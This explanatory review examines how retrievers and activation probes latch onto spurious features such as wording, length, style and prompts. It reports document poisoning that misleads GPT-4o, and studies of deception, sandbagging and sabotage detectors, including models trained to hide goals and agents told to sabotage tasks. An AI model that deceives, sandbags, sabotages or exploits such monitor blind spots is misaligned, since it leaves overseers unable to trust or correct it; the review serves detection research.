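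Fayyaz and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence with a false answer to each foil. Five of the six retrievers preferred this poisoned document in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs. They then had GPT-4o models answer the queries using the documents. With the genuine evidence, GPT-4o answered 93.6% correctly and GPT-4o mini 88.0%. The paper reports that the poisoned documents reduced performance by 34% compared with giving the model no document.

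### Same mathematics, different words

Reliance on exact wording hurts search more when relevant items are written to avoid the query's words. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) searched 117,088 competition mathematics problems with 500 queries. A language model had written disguised versions of problems, so that each query and its correct item shared their mathematics but not their wording. The collection also contained about three decoys per query, which kept the wording but changed the mathematics.

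The table gives the share of queries whose correct item came first, or among the first five or ten:

| Embedding model | Disguise | First | First five | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Light | 12.2% | 89.8% | 97.6% |
| Gemini | Heavy | 0.0% | 10.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen | Light | 8.6% | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| Qwen | Heavy | 0.0% | 2.8% | 21.0% |

With the heavy disguise, neither model ranked the correct item first for any query. The paper's abstract states that the correct item is nearly always in the top ten, but this is true only for the light disguise. With the heavy disguise, Qwen's top ten lacked the correct item for almost four queries in five. The paper also reports a more lenient score of 99% to 100%, but this score counts a decoy as a success, so it doesn't show that the model found the right mathematics.

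Decoys ranked first in 84% to 98% of failed searches. In at least 95% of failures, the top result was closer to the query in wording than the correct item was. In one example, a copy of the problem with one inequality reversed had a cosine similarity of 0.860 to the query. The correct version, with renamed variables, scored 0.821 and ranked fourth.

The scoring may slightly exaggerate how much heavy disguise hurts retrieval. The collection is the same at every level of disguise, so it still contains lightly disguised versions of a problem when the heavily disguised version is the target. Strict scoring appears to count these equivalent problems as wrong. This can't account for most of the failures, though, because a decoy ranked first in most of the failed searches.

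### Same task, different object

Rashid and Kellis ran a parallel test on agent trajectories, which are records of a task and the steps an agent took to complete it. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores with six task types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The researchers used 118 task instructions to search 336 trajectories, and varied what counted as a correct first result:

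| Correct result | Chance | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task type, any object | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same type, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same type, different object and receptacle | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

When the correct trajectory had to involve a different object and a different receptacle (where the agent puts the object), all three models scored below chance. Rashid and Kellis conclude that the rankings follow literal object names. Qwen's result is weak evidence for this, because its 13 correct results (11.0%) are within sampling error of the 17 or so expected by chance. MiniLM's eight correct results are harder to explain by chance.

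The object's name is a spurious feature only for a user who wants examples of the same procedure with other objects. An agent that has to heat an apple may learn most from a record of heating an apple, and by that standard the newer models did well.

The researchers then added a reranker, a second system that re-sorts the retriever's first results. They made one that looks only at surface text. It averages three measures: the overlap in words, the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and the ratio of their lengths. They measured success as the share of the recoverable gap that it closed:

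(new top-one accuracy − old top-one accuracy) / (top-ten accuracy − old top-one accuracy)

For lightly disguised mathematics, the lexical reranker made the ranking worse, widening the gap by 9.1% for Gemini and 4.8% for Qwen. Top-one accuracy was only about 4% for both. For heavily disguised mathematics, accuracy was zero with or without the reranker. On the trajectories, when the correct result had to involve a different object, the reranker closed 26% to 36% of the gap.

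The difference comes from the datasets. The mathematics collection had decoys that deliberately copied the query's wording, whereas in the household trajectories, words such as "heat" and "clean" indicate the type of task. On 40 of the trajectory queries, a reranker that compared only verbs produced most of the gain, and one that compared only nouns closed at most 12.5% of the gap. The lexical reranker also matched the instruction with just the task description of each trajectory, while the retriever's embeddings covered the full list of actions as well. Some of the reranker's gain may therefore come from comparing shorter, less diluted text.

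### Failures that more dimensions might fix

A retriever can also fail when no surface feature favours the wrong document. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a retriever needs to return every possible set of k documents from a collection of n. They required the lowest-scoring document in the set to beat the best one outside it by at least 2γ. With queries and documents of length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

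d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof treats the queries as points in space. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All the balls lie inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them.

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Few users need every possible set of 1,000 documents, but queries that combine conditions, such as "novels from 1849 or by George Sand", match documents that otherwise have little in common.

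Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test this with simple text. It has 50,000 short documents that list what a person likes and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?". Each query has two correct documents from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every pair in that group. The embedding models struggled to reach 20% Recall@100. When the researchers kept only those 46 documents, the best model's Recall@2 was still below 60%.

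Surface features can't easily explain these results, because the documents all have the same format and number of items, and the correct ones contain the query's words. Unfamiliar text doesn't explain them either, since training a model on similar examples raised its Recall@10 only from near zero to 2.8%.

A shortage of dimensions can't fully explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly instead of computing them from text, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. The embedding models had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions. They performed better with more, but evidently didn't use them well. Dilution may also contribute, because each document lists many things and the query is about only one.

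An analyst can edit the documents to tell whether a ranking failure comes from a surface feature or from too few embedding dimensions. If shortening a document or changing its wording to match the query corrects the ranking, a surface feature was probably responsible. If the edits make no difference but a model with more dimensions does better, the number of dimensions is a more likely cause.

### When brevity and word overlap are fair cues

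Some of the preferences Fayyaz and colleagues measured are reasonable. In the length test, both documents contain the answer, and many users would want the shorter one. A document that opens with the answer, or names the subject in every sentence, is also more likely to be about that subject. These preferences cause errors when they rank a document without the answer above one that has it, as in the foil test.

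Word overlap can be an excellent cue. BM25, a standard keyword method that gives more weight to rare words, was nearly perfect on LIMIT, where the correct documents repeat the query's words. Weller and colleagues then replaced the listed items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score on the 46 documents fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for a Qwen embedding model. It then scored below most of the embedding models.

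Rashid and Kellis suggest using their lexical reranker to test whether word overlap still indicates relevance among the candidates for the top ranks in a particular collection. Running it on a labelled sample takes very little compute. Shared words are a useful cue in that collection if the reranker improves the ranking, and misleading if it makes the ranking worse. The test also helps to interpret benchmarks, because a retriever that does well where overlap is informative may not have matched meanings at all.

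### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Writing style doesn't depend on the query, so a style that a retriever ranks highly gives a document an advantage in every search. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that retrievers tended to rank passages rewritten by a language model above human-written passages with the same meaning. They called this source bias and suggested that it occurs because machine-written text has a more focused meaning with less noise, which makes it easier to match.

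Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, proposed low perplexity as a more specific cause. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and it is usually low for machine-written text. They had a Llama 2 model rewrite documents with varying randomness in its word choice. As average perplexity fell, the average relevance score from the retriever ANCE rose, with correlations stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. These correlations between averages don't show how strong the link is for individual documents.

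The researchers also estimated the causal effect of perplexity by predicting each document's perplexity from whether a machine had written it, then predicting its relevance score from that estimate. The effect was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, but statistically significant in only 10. The method assumes that rewriting affects the score only by changing perplexity. In effect, it divides the score gap between machine and human text by their perplexity gap, so it would also count any effect of length or vocabulary as an effect of perplexity.

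A more direct test went against this explanation. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, attached a word-prediction layer to each retriever to compute perplexity from its internal vectors. When they compared human and machine versions of the same passage, the version with lower perplexity received the higher relevance score only about half the time, as it would by chance. For Contriever on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the figure was 42.2%. The added layer came from the original BERT model and may not suit a retriever after further training, but a strong effect of perplexity should still have been visible.

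Xion and Nejdl attribute the preference to training data instead. Their measure was the difference in ranking quality between human and machine passages, as a percentage of the average of the two. Without MS MARCO training, Contriever favoured human text by 19.9% on SciFact and 17.7% on NQ320K, a set of questions with Wikipedia passages. After MS MARCO training, it favoured machine text by 25.5% and 22.6%, respectively.

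The other results are less clear than the paper suggests. After MS MARCO training, four retrievers on two datasets favoured machine text in seven of eight cases, but in three of the eight, training moved the ranking towards human text. The training also damaged some of the models. On SciFact, one model ranked the relevant human passage first for 21.7% of queries before training and 3.0% afterwards.

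Training on other data gives stronger evidence. When the researchers trained the same four retrievers on human-written passages from NQ320K, all four favoured human text on that dataset, by 33% to 96%. When they trained on machine-written versions of those passages instead, Contriever favoured machine text by 50%, but another of the four still favoured human text.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, though not always by a significant margin. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without relevance labels gave mixed results. When the researchers trained three of the unlabelled retrievers on MS MARCO, 34 of 42 results moved towards machine-written text.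 The machine-written passages were often shorter, but lengthening them changed only the size of the preference, not its direction.

Retrievers can learn this preference from relevance labels because relevant passages differ in style from other passages. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. The average embedding shift from non-relevant to relevant passages also pointed in a similar direction to the shift from human to machine text. But neither perplexity nor vocabulary specificity explains much of the variation in relevance scores. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was no stronger than −0.033, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation.

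The preference for machine text is therefore common in retrievers that learn from relevance labels, but it isn't a general property of embeddings, and perplexity explains at most a small part of it. Results also depend on how researchers measure the preference. The general-purpose model E5 favoured machine text in both of Xion and Nejdl's datasets, but was neutral or favoured human text in Huang and colleagues' versions. Xion and Nejdl counted only relevant passages, while Huang and colleagues counted the source of every passage in the top five. Most of the machine text in these tests came from Llama 2, so the size of the effect for text from newer models is uncertain. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that the preferences of keyword methods vary, so these methods don't avoid the issue either.

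### Hard negatives and fine-tuning

The choice of unmatched passages, or negatives, also affects how strongly a retriever prefers machine-written text. Developers often use hard negatives, which look relevant to a query but aren't labeled relevant. A simpler choice is the relevant passages of other queries in the batch. These have the typical style of relevant passages, so style does little to help the model tell them from the query's own match, just as source doesn't help when the whole batch comes from one source.

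Huang and colleagues trained retrievers with each kind of negative and measured their preference for human- or machine-written text on a scale from −1 (all top-five passages are machine-written) to 1 (all are human-written). The average was −0.023 with negatives from the batch alone, −0.097 with one hard negative added per query, and −0.109 with only the hard negative. Hard negatives therefore strengthened an unwanted preference for machine-written text, but they also made the retrievers rank relevant documents more accurately. An ideal hard negative would match the relevant passage in style and length and differ only in content.

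Fine-tuning on relevance labels has a similar trade-off. In tests by Fayyaz and colleagues, Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO placed the correct passage in the top ten for 71% of queries on a standard question set, compared with 41% without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version also had one of the strongest position biases. More labels of the same kind may not reduce this bias, because training on them rewards the model for using any feature that relevant passages happen to share.

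### What a reranker can recover

A language model used as a reranker reads the query and the candidates together, so it doesn't have to compress each document into one vector beforehand. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 queries from the small version of LIMIT, and it answered every query correctly.

Reranking was much less reliable in the tests by Rashid and Kellis. They gave three language models the top ten results and asked each to pick the item with the same mathematics or procedure. The table shows how much of the recoverable gap they closed when the candidates came from the Gemini embedding model:

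| Reranker | Mathematics, light disguise | Mathematics, heavy disguise | Trajectories, different object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 43.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.1% | 10.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 44.7% | 22.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | about half the figure with reasoning | 44.4% | 45.5% |

Every reranker helped, but the best in one column could be among the worst in another. Asking Gemini to reason step by step roughly doubled its gain under the light disguise but halved it under the heavy one. Rashid and Kellis suspect that longer reasoning led it towards the most recognisable variant of the problem, but they didn't confirm this.

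Some of the gains from reranking may come from memorization. When Gemini reranked the Gemini embedding model's results under the heavy disguise, the gain was 19.8 percentage points larger on well-known competitions than on the rest. The other five combinations of reranker and embedding model also showed larger gains on well-known competitions, but none of those differences was clearly above zero.

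A reranker also can't recover an item that the retriever left out. Under the heavy disguise, the Gemini embedding model's top ten contained the correct item for 55.4% of queries, which limits the reranker's top-one accuracy. Closing 44.4% of the gap between zero and that limit raises accuracy to only about 25%. With Qwen's candidates, even a perfect reranker could reach only 21%. A longer candidate list raises the limit but gives the reranker more text to process for every query.

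Better ranking doesn't always improve the final answer. Rashid and Kellis had a language model solve 210 of the mathematics problems with no retrieved text, with a misleading problem, or with an equivalent problem and its solution. Accuracy was between 67% and 70% in all three cases. The model was already correct on at least 97% of the problems it could finish within its output limit, so even perfect retrieval could help little.

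## Activation probes that react to style, format or instructions

An activation probe can make the same kind of mistake as a retriever, because any feature that moves the activations along the probe's weights changes the score, even a feature unrelated to deception or sabotage. But a probe's weights come from labelled examples, so engineers have some control over which features affect the score.

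### From labelled examples to an alarm

To build a deception probe, engineers collect honest and deceptive responses, run the language model on each, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups using the model's activations at one layer. They then score a set of ordinary conversations and choose a threshold that only a small share, such as 1%, would score above. In use, a response that scores above the threshold can go to a person or a monitor that uses more compute for review.

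False alarms matter because most responses are honest. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 96% of those but flags 1% of honest ones. The probe would correctly flag 96 out of 100,000 responses and wrongly flag 999. A spurious feature that raises the scores of honest text worsens this ratio.

Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random deceptive response a higher score than a random honest one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still raise far too many alarms.

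### How style enters the score

The simplest probe takes the average activation of the deceptive examples, μ_D, and subtracts the average of the honest ones, μ_H. The result is its weight vector w. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe this difference-of-means method and its variants. Measured from the honest average, the score of an activation x is

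score(x) = (μ_D − μ_H) · (x − μ_H)

Suppose the first coordinate of the activations represents style and the second represents deception. The honest training texts have a neutral style and average (0, 0). The deceptive ones are all melodramatic and average (3, 1). The weights are then (3, 1), and the four possible kinds of text score as follows:

| Text | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, neutral | (0, 0) | 0 |
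| Deceptive, neutral | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Honest, melodramatic | (3, 0) | 9 |
| Deceptive, melodramatic | (3, 1) | 10 |

The training data contain only the kinds of text in the top and bottom rows, which the probe separates perfectly. But with a threshold of 5, halfway between their scores, it flags every honest text in the melodramatic style and misses every deceptive text in the neutral style.

The classes differ three times as much in style as in deception. Style therefore gets three times the weight, and a change of style moves the activation three times as far, so style counts nine times as much in the score. In general, if the features lie in perpendicular directions and the classes differ by δ in one of them, that feature contributes δ² to the score.

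Tyagi and Heimersheim describe a variant that multiplies the weights by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which reduces the weight of features that vary a lot. If style has a variance of 9 within each class and deception a variance of 1, the weights become (1/3, 1). The honest melodramatic text and the deceptive neutral one then both score 1, so the probe does better than before but still can't tell them apart. Logistic regression, the most common method, has a similar limit when style and label always match in training, as source and topic did in the bills and tweets example.

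### What balanced training data changes

Now suppose half the texts in each class are neutral and half are melodramatic. The honest average is (1.5, 0) and the deceptive average is (1.5, 1), so the weights are (0, 1). Style is still the strongest feature in the activations, but it no longer affects the score.

When the spurious feature is strong, the classes must be closely balanced on it. If a share a of the deceptive texts and a share b of the honest ones are melodramatic, the classes differ by 3(a − b) in style. Switching a text to the melodramatic style then raises its score by 9(a − b), while deception raises it by 1. Style therefore outweighs deception unless the two shares are within about 11 percentage points of each other. With shares of 60% and 40%, style counts for 1.8 times as much as deception.

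A probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts can still rely on style, because the two groups can differ in style. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes trained on equally large classes were often highly accurate while relying heavily on spurious correlations. To prevent this, engineers have to balance the spurious feature within each class or erase its directions from the activations, and both methods require them to know about the feature.

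### A probe trained on two instructions

Much of the recent research builds on a probe by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. To train the probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a language model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. In both cases they insert the same factual statement as the model's response, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the". They then train a logistic regression to predict from each token's activation which prompt came before it. They leave out the last five tokens so the probe can't learn from whether the statement is true.

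The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests for behaviors such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code that sets the threshold had a discrepancy. When they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught fell to 73.2%.

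Each statement appears in both classes, so its topic, length and wording cancel out when we subtract the averages, leaving the effect of the instruction. The training data contain no actual deception, since the model doesn't write the responses and their endings are left out. If an instruction to play a dishonest person also makes the model treat the text as fiction, for example, the probe's weights will reflect that too.

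The probe's false alarms fit this explanation. Natarajan and colleagues found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest the probe may respond to a mismatch between what the model says and what its role calls for.

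Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on text that resembles deception but isn't meant to deceive. The text included sarcasm, games in which the model openly gives wrong answers, characters such as a medieval peasant with outdated beliefs, and translations of a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. Many of the examples contain false statements, so they are harder to classify than ordinary honest text, but a monitor that can't distinguish them from deception would waste much of its reviewers' time.

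### The choice of prompt matters most

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and varied four parts of the training setup. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

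These shares depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each part. They wrote 57 prompt pairs but tried only three layers. Still, the difference-of-means formula predicts this result, because only the prompts differ between the two classes.

The researchers then tested whether better prompts could improve the probe. They wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, along with more general pairs, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

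| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt pair | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, which favours probes that scored well by luck. When they picked the best probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so luck doesn't fully explain the gain.

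They also created a test set for each deception type to see whether an operator could choose the right probe in advance. Knowing the type of deception helps, but not reliably. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight cases, compared with three expected by chance.

The largest gain came on a part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. The default probe's AUROC there was 0.374, and a probe for lying under pressure reached 0.697. The default probe did worse than guessing, so reversing its scores would have raised its AUROC to 0.626. More than three quarters of the gain could come from correcting the direction of its scores.

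Probes trained on each test dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain enough information to separate the classes, although these probes may also have relied on quirks of each dataset.

### Pirates, poets and robots

The instruction can also change how a model writes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, had four Gemma 3 models answer factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, and trained probes on the last token of each answer. On similar answers the probes were almost perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then added an instruction to write in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a poet or a robot, to both the honest and the deceptive prompts:

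| Model size (parameters) | AUROC without a style | Average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 |

Kumar attributes this drop to a style difference between the original honest and deceptive answers, which the new instruction removed by giving both the same style. In the worked example, this would shrink the gap between the classes from 10 to 1, and a gap that small can disappear in noise. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which would explain why the largest model's probe did worst. A style that moved every activation by the same amount couldn't explain the drop, because it would shift the honest and deceptive scores equally. That could ruin the threshold but would leave the AUROC unchanged.

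As a remedy, Kumar added honest and deceptive answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data, and tested the new probes on the other four. This balances the classes, since each added style occurs in both. The table gives the average AUROC on the four styles left out of training:

| Probe | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no added styles | 0.778 | 0.485 |
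| Second experiment, no added styles | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four added styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The added styles helped with both models, and sarcasm was the only new style on which the improved probes scored below 0.98. But for the larger model, most of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983 happened before Kumar added any styles. Kumar attributes the difference between the experiments to the change from layer 27 in the first to layer 34 in the second. The paper's figures suggest that the layer mattered more than the added styles, which contributed about 0.06, yet Kumar concludes that narrow training data entirely explain why larger models' probes were more fragile.

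### Tests that look like tests

Some probes are meant to detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This ability matters because tests are misleading if a model behaves well only during them. Researchers often train such probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four answers labelled A to D.

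To separate format from purpose, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had a language model rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions. For casual prompts from an evaluation, she used the opening lines of dialogues in a reasoning test. She trained one probe on the usual two groups, matched for length, and another on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B:

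| Prompts | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from an evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's classifications matched the format almost perfectly. When Devbunova had chat requests rewritten in an academic tone but not in a benchmark format, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so formal language alone didn't trigger it.

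It is less clear what the balanced probe learned. Both kinds of deployment prompt came from the same collection of chats and none of the evaluation prompts did, so a probe could succeed by recognising material from that collection. Both probes also classified as ordinary use every prompt from two sets of harmful requests used in safety testing. The model may also represent these prompts as real requests, but the result does not support the idea that the balanced probe detects evaluation in general.

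*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites Devbunova's result as a reason to control for such artefacts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task in a similar style and length, but one presents it as a user's request and the other as a test. This rules out format and topic as explanations. However, some of the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark, so the probe could still be responding to those words.

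### Instructions, intentions and lies

Natarajan and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that instruction-based probes detect an intention to deceive. This would explain why the prompts matter so much, since each would evoke a different kind of intention, while the choice of facts would change only the content. But the results would be the same if the probes only recognised certain instructions.

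In 29% to 41% of Kumar's supposedly deceptive examples, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer despite its instructions. The probe detected these unconfirmed cases about as well as confirmed lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively for the largest model. It might have detected an intention to lie that the model failed to carry out, or it might have reacted only to the prompt, and these explanations are hard to separate.

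A general signal of intention should also carry over to other lies. For the largest model, Kumar's probe had an AUROC of only 0.147 on MASK. A score so far below 0.5 means the probe picked up a real difference between honest and deceptive answers, but in the opposite direction from its training data.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun orbits the Earth, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. In the first version of the test, true answers followed the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and false answers followed a prompt to play the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second version, both true and false answers followed the character's prompt.

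They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in square ones, "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
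| Honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers after the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The instruction-based probe fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the label. The score of the probe in the fourth row hardly changed, because the prompt was already balanced in its training data. But that probe had the worst score on the obedience test, so balancing the prompt didn't protect it against other spurious features.

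The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Part of its training data consists of yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. The researchers included both answers to each question and labelled them by truth, so the true answer disobeys the instruction. They acknowledge that the probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the test resembles the training data. The score of 0.976 with the same prompt is better evidence, because none of the characters appeared in the training data.

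Some spurious features probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Whether these are failures depends on what the operator wants. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users receive false information whether or not the model is playing a role. Someone who thinks an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying would want the probe to ignore role-played answers.

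### When detecting a correlate is enough

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that a detector helps auditors find problems, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The stronger is that it supports confident claims about what a model believes, which would require a much more reliable detector.

Kumar suggests that a probe for deceptive instructions could serve the weaker purpose, since it would flag a model under such instructions even when its answer is correct. This would help little if the operator can read the system prompt. It would help more if models that learned to lie in training, without instructions, had similar activations.

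To test this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female or the fact that they deliberately do badly on maths questions. They kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. When ordinary models lied on request, the instruction-based probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it classified correctly. On the trained models, its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

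The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still contained some information about lying. But the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. This can happen when a spurious feature moves all the scores in the same direction. An AUROC of 0.75 could be useful for an audit that ranks responses for human review, but an automatic alarm would need a new threshold.

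A probe trained on the answer to "Did you lie?" did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the full reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favours the language model because the researchers used the reasoning to select the training examples.

### Training on a handful of examples

Developers may have very few real examples of a model misbehaving, which makes balancing harder. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this with spam detection and dishonest answers from MASK. When they had one to ten positive examples (spam or dishonest answers), using all available negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of each. The average AUROC of the five best probes rose by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for MASK. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost vanished.

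The difference-of-means formula suggests why. If individual activations have a total variance of V around their class average, the error in the weights has variance

V/n₊ + V/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4V. Raising the negatives to 1,750, the number in the spam experiment, lowers it to about 0.2V, but no number of negatives can lower it further. If all five spam emails happen to advertise the same product, that product still enters the weights.

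The gains also carried over poorly from email to text messages. When the email probes were tested on text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 3 percentage points.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples. Doubling the number this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but a tenfold or twentyfold increase made the probes worse. They suspect that the probes began to detect the style of the generated text, which appeared only in the positive class. Having the same language model write some of the negative examples should reduce this problem.

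### Detecting sabotage

The strongest favourable results come from probes trained on far more varied data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model's last response contains a statement it should know to be false. They used equal numbers of true and false cases and controlled for conversation length and number of messages.

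Much of the dataset also separates lying from the presence of an earlier lie. The researchers took conversations with honest or deceptive answers and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". The original answer and the added reply occur in all four combinations of honest and deceptive. After a lie, "No" is an honest reply, so the earlier lie alone doesn't determine the label.

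The researchers tested the probes on AI agents in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Every agent had a legitimate task, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden, harmful one. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", scored the replies "Yes" and "No" separately, and subtracted one score from the other. As with a controlled pair, the subtraction cancels effects common to both replies. If an agent's writing style adds 9 to a linear probe's score for each reply, the difference stays the same. Some of the probes were nonlinear, and for those the cancellation is only approximate.

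The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the agent Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe's detection rate for sabotage steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. The researchers set the detection thresholds on the test data, so detection rates may be lower in practice. Several commercial models also did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many requests, which makes the comparison easier for the probes.

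The agents that committed sabotage had been told to, so a probe could again have detected the instruction instead of the sabotage. But the researchers counted the steps before the sabotage began as negative examples, and the agent already had its instructions during those steps. A probe that responded only to the instruction would have flagged those steps too. This makes the result more convincing than a test in which each class has its own prompt.

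The probes also did fairly well on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which Cooney and colleagues had trained. The task was to separate a model's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the one that hid its ability in maths. However, a simpler method worked about as well. It asked the model whether it had been truthful and used the probability the model gave to "Yes" or "No". Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

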